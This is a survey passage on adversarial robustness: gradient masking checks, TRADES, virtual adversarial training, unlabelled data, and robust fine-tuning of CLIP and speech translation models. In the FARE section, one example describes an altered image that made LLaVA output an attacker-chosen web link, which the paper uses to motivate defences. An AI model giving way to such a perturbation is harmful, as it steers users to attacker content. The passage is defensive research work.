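Most runs are stable at β = 6, the usual value, and later results are consistent with this. The small CIFAR-10 network that Teymourian and colleagues trained with TRADES at this value scored about 46% under both PGD at 9/255 and AutoAttack at 8/255. A network with severe gradient masking would have scored far higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. Their networks that collapsed on medical images failed in a different way, because no test overstated their accuracy.

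Even a low failure rate matters when papers report only a few runs. If one run in ten goes wrong, an experiment with three seeds has a 27% chance of including at least one bad network. The recommended range for β also starts at 1, well within the range where Li and colleagues saw problems, and the gain in clean accuracy gives researchers a reason to choose a small β.

Cross-entropy training produces masking too. One example is the network that Gowal's group trained against the margin loss. Switching to the TRADES update roughly halved its six-point drop between the weak and strong tests. Gowal's group also notes that training with fewer than seven attack steps often produces masked networks unless one takes special care. Li's "instability" is different from the jumping gradients that Dong and colleagues measured, and TRADES was the steadier method in their measurements.

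Later papers have cited Li's result more than they have tested it. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, lists the safety of TRADES among five points on which published work conflicts, and attributes the conflict to differences in settings. His testing toolkit screens models with FOSC before running attacks that need more compute, and he reports that the screen correctly identified masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. He did not repeat the TRADES training runs, so the failure rates for those runs still come from one group's experiments.

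### Checks that expose the problem

Each check below changes the attack and compares the scores before and after. All the examples except the one in the last row come from networks already described.

| Check | Sound network | Masked network |
|---|---|---|
| Run AutoAttack after PGD | TRADES on CIFAR-10: 56.43 to 53.08 | Unstable TRADES run: 28.72 to 10.42 |
| Take more steps | TRADES, 20 to 1,000 steps: 56.61 to 56.43 | Released logit-pairing network: a sharp fall from 20 to 100 steps |
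| Use larger steps and many starts | Adversarial training on MNIST: 95.2 to 88.0 | Logit squeezing: 70.6 to 5.0 |
| Use no gradients | TRADES: Square Attack is weaker, leaving 59.43 against 53.10 for the best gradient attack | Xiao and colleagues' network: Square Attack is stronger, leaving 20.44 against 32.34 |
| Raise the budget | Accuracy falls steadily, and reaches zero if the attacker may change anything | Accuracy rises at some larger budgets |

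The last check works because a larger perturbation set contains every smaller one, so a competent attack can't do worse with a larger budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a violation in networks that classify images from paper ballots, where Auto-PGD behaved erratically as the budget grew. Other networks in the same paper had gradients of exactly zero because of the rounding problem that the difference of logits ratio was designed to avoid. Dividing the logits by a constant is a quick test for this problem, since it changes no predictions but can restore the gradient. When Croce and Hein did this to Atzmon and colleagues' network, plain PGD's estimate of robustness went from nearly useless to much more accurate.

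No single check is enough to show that a model's robustness is real. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes on sound networks, and the loss levelled off below what Auto-PGD reached, so robust accuracy that stops falling as steps increase may still be too high. For the TRADES network, most of the drop in robust accuracy from 56.43% to 53.08% came from switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to the difference of logits ratio.

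Gradient-free attacks can also miss adversarial examples. On MNIST, SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points, left logit squeezing at 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with restarts left it at 5.0%. The gradient-free Square Attack is the strongest single attack on both the TRADES network and Mądry's on MNIST, so both kinds of training may cause a mild form of gradient masking on that dataset.

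AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Talluri cites a 2025 attack by Guo and colleagues that reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defences. Researchers have also built randomised ensembles of masked networks that, by their estimate, score close to the best under AutoAttack but have almost no accuracy against an attack designed for them. A defence that changes how gradients flow therefore needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

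The choice of checkpoint needs the same care as the final test. Gowal's group advise using strong attacks on the validation images for early stopping. The CIFAR-100 runs show why, since the masked network ranks first under ten-step PGD. Running AutoAttack on a few hundred held-out images for the few checkpoints with the best PGD scores takes little computation compared with training. It would have distinguished those two runs, whose AutoAttack scores differ by nearly ten points.

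## What can a loss that needs no labels be used for?

A penalty on output change compares two predictions of the same network, so it works on unlabelled images. Adversarial cross-entropy needs a target, so it works on an unlabelled image only after someone assigns one.

### Virtual adversarial training

The idea is older than TRADES. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, used it to raise clean accuracy when labels are scarce. Their loss is

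$$\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}} -\log p_y(x) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{\text{all images}} \max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(\overline{p(x)}\,\|\,p(x+r)\big)$$

where N_l is the number of labelled images, N the number of all images, and the bar again marks a prediction that the update treats as a constant. The frozen prediction serves as a "virtual" label. Apart from the 2-norm budget, the frozen target and the unlabelled images, this is the TRADES objective.

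The attack in virtual adversarial training is much shorter than the ten-step attack in TRADES. Close to the clean image, the worst perturbation r points along the top eigenvector of H, the matrix JᵀFJ from the small-perturbation analysis. Power iteration finds that direction by starting from a random unit vector d and repeatedly replacing it with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication by H stretches d more along the top eigenvector than in other directions, so d turns towards it.

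One backward pass gives the direction of Hd without building H, because the gradient of the divergence at the nearby point x + ξd is about ξHd. Miyato and colleagues used ξ = 10⁻⁶ and found that a single iteration was enough. Each update takes three backward passes, one each for the attack, the penalty and the labelled images.

The earlier network with two inputs and three classes shows why one iteration can be enough. At the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a budget of 0.1, a perturbation that raises both inputs equally gives a divergence of 0.0030. One iteration from that direction raises the divergence to 0.0099, the maximum to two digits. The larger eigenvalue of H is 31 times the smaller one, so the iteration shrinks the component of d that belongs to the smaller eigenvalue 31-fold relative to the other component. On real images, the gain comes mostly from removing directions in which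 H has eigenvalue zero. With ten classes, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so one multiplication removes the other 3,063 directions.

The table gives test error rates after training on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The comparison method applies the same penalty to random perturbations instead of adversarial ones.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Random perturbation | Virtual adversarial |
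|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56 | 14.87 |

The penalty is high wherever the decision boundary passes close to an image, so training pushes the boundary into regions with few images, and the model extends the known labels to the rest of each cluster. This helps only if the classes form separate clusters. When every MNIST image had a label, virtual adversarial training had an error rate of 0.64% and adversarial training on the true labels had 0.71%, a difference of about one standard deviation.

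### Penalise the change, or invent the labels?

Two groups used unlabelled images in training for robustness in 2019. Boundary error depends mainly on how stable the predictions are, so unlabelled images should help reduce it.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac et al., 2019) compares two ways of using unlabelled images. One adds the KL penalty on those images, with the clean prediction frozen. The other trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the rest, and then trains on those pseudo-labels with adversarial cross-entropy. The CIFAR-10 experiments kept the labels of 4,000 images and used up to 32,000 others without labels. The SVHN experiments kept 1,000 labels and used up to 60,000 other images without labels. The figures are accuracies under a 20-step attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10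 and 0.01 for SVHN.

| Use of the other images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 66.0 |
| KL penalty | 45.4 | 82.9 |
| KL penalty and pseudo-labels | 54.1 | 84.4 |
| True labels | 55.5 | 86.2 |

Pseudo-labels alone did significantly better than the penalty alone on CIFAR-10 and about as well on SVHN. Using both came within two points of training with the true labels.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran a cleaner test of what the pseudo-labels add, using all the CIFAR-10 labels and the 500,000 extra images described earlier. Their main method uses the TRADES loss, in which the pseudo-label appears only in the clean cross-entropy, although the method is often cited as an example of adversarial cross-entropy on pseudo-labels. The alternative uses the extra images only in the KL penalty. Both rows below are for a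 WRN-28-10 under the same attack, with 40 steps and five restarts.

| Loss on the extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| KL penalty and clean cross-entropy on pseudo-labels | 89.7 | 62.5 |

The published TRADES network, which is slightly larger and saw no extra images, reaches 84.9% clean accuracy and 55.4% robust accuracy. Half a million extra images therefore add about one point of robust accuracy when they are used only in the penalty, and about seven when they also have pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues suggest that fixed labels help because they are already accurate. The network that produced them classified 96.0% of test images correctly, while the robust network, whose own predictions are the targets in the penalty, never gets close to that accuracy.

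They also tried rewarding confident predictions on the unlabelled images, which had helped Miyato and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 error of a larger network from 14.18% to 13.15%. In robust training, it hurt. On a small WRN-40-2, raising the weight on this term from 0 to 0.6 cut robust accuracy from 53.6% to 43.4%, and a weight of 3 cut it to 15.4%. The literal cross-entropy version of TRADES contains the same term with weight β, usually 6. The true labels would limit its effect there, but the result is another reason to prefer KL. Freezing the clean prediction made no difference on the WRN-40-2.

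Pseudo-labels also work better than the penalty when the loss is adversarial cross-entropy. On the same extra images, the cross-entropy network in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* has 8.6 points more clean accuracy and two points more robust accuracy than the network trained with the penalty alone. The robust accuracy gap is probably too large, because the penalty-only figure matches the one from Carmon and colleagues' stronger attack. When both losses use pseudo-labels, TRADES keeps the one-point lead over cross-entropy that Gowal and colleagues measured.

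### How good must the invented labels be?

Unlabelled images can improve robustness even when a classifier gives many of them the wrong label. Uesato and colleagues found that robust accuracy stayed roughly flat as the labelling classifier's error rate rose from 7% to 23%. At 48%, it was still 6.3 points higher than with no unlabelled images. In ordinary training, however, clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each point of label error. They argue that the extra images mostly teach stability. This fits how adversarial cross-entropy works, since an image of a frog labelled "cat" still trains the network to give one answer throughout that image's perturbation set.

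Carmon and colleagues measured how much imperfect labels reduce robust accuracy on SVHN, which has 531,000 extra images with known labels. At a perturbation radius of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% when they had pseudo-labels and 86.4% when they had their true labels.

Both groups proved a version of this for a simple problem in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. Learning a robust classifier there takes more examples than learning an accurate one, by a factor that grows with the square root of the input dimension. Nearly all the additional examples can be unlabelled, and in Uesato and colleagues' version a single label is enough.

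Irrelevant images do more damage than wrong labels. In Carmon and colleagues' version of the Gaussian problem, if only half of the unlabelled points come from the two classes, one needs four times as many points in total. Uesato and colleagues saw this problem in practice. With 200,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, their WRN-34 reached 53.35% accuracy under a strong attack, against 52.58% for TRADES without extra images. With 500,000 images, accuracy under attack fell to 48.99%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.85% to 78.34%. Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000 images from the same collection, but gained seven points.

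The selection procedures probably explain much of the difference. Uesato and colleagues searched by keyword and then ranked the images by the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has to assign every image to one of ten classes. Carmon and colleagues trained their selector with an eleventh class for images that belong to none of the ten. The training settings also differed, and Carmon and colleagues say they can't tell from the two papers which robust loss is better.

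### The same penalty with a guarantee

Carmon and colleagues also tested the penalty with randomised smoothing, a certification method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. If that class wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation within a certain 2-norm radius can change the result. To make the base network tolerate noise, one can train it with either cross-entropy between the label and the noisy prediction or the clean cross-entropy plus a KL penalty between the clean and noisy predictions.

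On a ResNet-110, the KL version lowered clean accuracy by roughly three points and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 13 points. On a WRN-28-10, cross-entropy did better at radii below 0.25 and the KL version did better above that. This resembles Teymourian and colleagues' tests, where TRADES was behind against weak attackers and ahead against strong ones. Gradient masking can't produce the certified result, but training against random noise is a different problem from training against a worst-case attack.

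Adding the 500,000 unlabelled images also raised the share of test images with a guarantee at a maximum-norm budget of 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

### Making CLIP robust

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and its description get similar embeddings. To classify a picture, CLIP embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a frog" for each class and picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the task. CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports that its average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 65.60% to 0.35% under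 attack at 2/255.

Chengzhi Mao's group proposed TeCoA, the cross-entropy remedy, in 2023. It fine-tunes the image network on ImageNet with adversarial cross-entropy, using each image's similarities to the 1,000 class sentences as logits. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) notes that the resulting robustness carries over to other datasets without more training.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two weaknesses in TeCoA. The loss protects only the relationships between pictures and the ImageNet sentences, so it can distort the embeddings of everything else. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so the length can drift. This affects systems that feed CLIP's embeddings to a language model, because they use the length as well as the direction.

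Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. With φ for the image network during fine-tuning and φ₀ for the original one, the loss is

$$\max_{x'\in B(x)} \big\|\phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

This is an output-divergence loss with a fixed target, so a constant network can't lower it to zero, and it needs no separate term for accuracy. If the loss reaches zero, every clean training image also keeps the embedding it had before fine-tuning. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity between an image and any sentence changes by at most twice the distance the image's embedding moves, divided by the embedding's original length. If an embedding has length 10 and moves by 1, no similarity changes by more than 0.2.

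They fine-tuned each version for two epochs on ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They then put the fine-tuned image networks into two systems that answer questions about pictures and left the language models unchanged. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, averaged over two captioning and two question-answering tasks. The averages combine scores on two scales, so they aren't percentages.

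| Image network | Training radius | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE beat TeCoA in every column with LLaVA and in all but one with OpenFlamingo. In that column, the 2/255 version of FARE scored 11.9 under the stronger attack, against TeCoA's 13.3. In one example, an altered street photograph made LLaVA reply with a web link chosen by the attacker. With either robust image network, LLaVA described the street instead, and its description was more accurate with FARE.

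### What should the original model protect?

Later methods also use the original CLIP as a guide, but they differ in what they hold fixed. Cui, Guan and Zhang fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet with each method and tested the resulting models at the training radius of 2/255.

| Method | The perturbed image should match | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | the correct label | 49.20 | 26.33 |
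| FARE | the original embedding | 57.09 | 29.34 |
| PMG-AFT | the label and the original model's predictions | 54.08 | 31.99 |
| AGFT | the original model's softened predictions | 56.35 | 33.60 |
| TRAG | the label and a weighted version of the original embedding | 59.60 | 35.09 |

FARE's lead over TeCoA in robust accuracy grew with the perturbation budget, from 0.2 points at 1/255 to 3.9 points at 4/255. The methods that match predictions are more robust than FARE but slightly less accurate.

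The authors explain the difference with the same expansion that applies to TRADES. Write Δ for the shift in a picture's embedding, after scaling it to length 1. Matching embeddings penalises ‖Δ‖², which is the same in all directions. Matching predictions over a list of sentences with embeddings s₁, s₂ and so on penalises approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\big((s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta\big)^2$$

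where p holds the original model's probabilities and τ is CLIP's temperature, a constant that scales the similarities. The weights p_i p_j also appeared in the squared error inside the KL divergence, and they cause the same trouble. If the original model gives a picture the probabilities 0.98 for "frog", 0.01 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", the weight on the cat–dog direction is only 0.0001. The picture can drift from "cat" to "dog" almost for free, which doesn't matter on ImageNet but may matter on a later task.

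TRAG, the paper's own method, tries to get the advantages of both. It nudges the word embeddings of many known sentences, records the directions in which the text network's output moves, and penalises drift more strongly in those directions. Part of its lead in the table comes from ImageNet, which is both one of the 16 datasets and the one used for fine-tuning. Without ImageNet, its lead over AGFT in robust accuracy shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.0.

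All the comparisons in that table come from a team that has its own competing method, and earlier rankings haven't held up well. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported that its method, TGA-ZSR, had 23.84% higher robust accuracy than FARE. In Cui, Guan and Zhang's test, the two methods had nearly the same robust accuracy (29.32% and 29.34%), and TGA-ZSR's clean accuracy was 4.5 points lower.

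Transfer is also uneven. On EuroSAT, a ten-class set of satellite images, the original CLIP has a clean accuracy of 43.72%. FARE reduces it to 17.59% and TeCoA to 19.59%, and no method in the comparison exceeds 23%. FARE trains on ImageNet, which has few satellite images, and it keeps embeddings close to the original CLIP's only for the images it trains on.

### When the perturbation isn't a small ball

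A penalty on output change needs only two versions of an input that should get the same output, even if they are numerically far apart. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* also trained a WRN-40-2 to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image. Its attack tries ten random transformations and keeps the worst. An ordinary network had 94.6% clean accuracy and 0.2% under this attack, while the robust network had 95.0% and 73.9%. Adding unlabelled images raised the robust network's accuracies to 95.8% and 75.1%, so this kind of robustness did not reduce clean accuracy.

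Language is further from the image setting because words are discrete and can't be changed slightly. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow adapted virtual adversarial training to text in 2017 by perturbing word embeddings. These perturbations can be confined to a norm ball, as with images, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any word.

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, study models that translate speech directly into text in another language. Their attack replaces nouns, verbs and adjectives with other inflections, such as "happy" for "happiness", as a non-native speaker might. A greedy search picks the replacements that damage the translation most. Because generating adversarial speech takes a lot of computation, they train the model to give spoken and written words similar embeddings, then insert the embeddings of altered written words into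 the representation of clean speech.

Their fine-tuning loss combines both ideas from this report. It is the cross-entropy between the reference translation and the output on the altered input, plus λ times the KL divergence from the clean output to the altered one. They measure translation quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. As λ rose from 1 to 10, BLEU on altered speech improved until about λ = 8, while BLEU on the original recordings fell. Raising β in TRADES has a similar effect. They note that a larger λ also gives the translation loss less relative weight, so the fall on original recordings may not come from the penalty itself.

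Across four language pairs, the method scored 3.4 BLEU points higher on altered speech than an ordinary model. On the original recordings, it scored 0.6 points lower than the model it started from, which was slightly worse than the ordinary model on three of the pairs. Fine-tuning with plain cross-entropy on 50,000 synthetic recordings of altered sentences raised the score on altered speech by another 1.4 points, but the resulting model scored 3.6 points lower than the ordinary model on the original recordings. The two approaches differ in their training data and model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term.

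Only part of the theory carries over to these settings. The split of robust error into natural and boundary error holds for any set of permitted inputs that includes the original, so it covers rotated images. The proof of the TRADES bound also doesn't depend on the shape of the set. But the Jacobian formulas, the quadratic approximation to KL and the power iteration all assume that a perturbation can be made arbitrarily small. A change from "happiness" to "happy" has no smaller version, so those results don't apply to it. The bounds on classification error also don't apply to translation, which has no classes and is measured here by BLEU.

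Changing words in the input can also change the right answer. A human evaluation found that the inflection attack preserves meaning in written English, but swapping "walks" for "walked" changes the tense, and a good translation should change tense too. The KL term penalises the model for making that change. Pang and colleagues raised the same objection to TRADES for images, where a budget of 8/255 keeps the problem small. For text, the only safeguard is the choice of which substitutions to allow.
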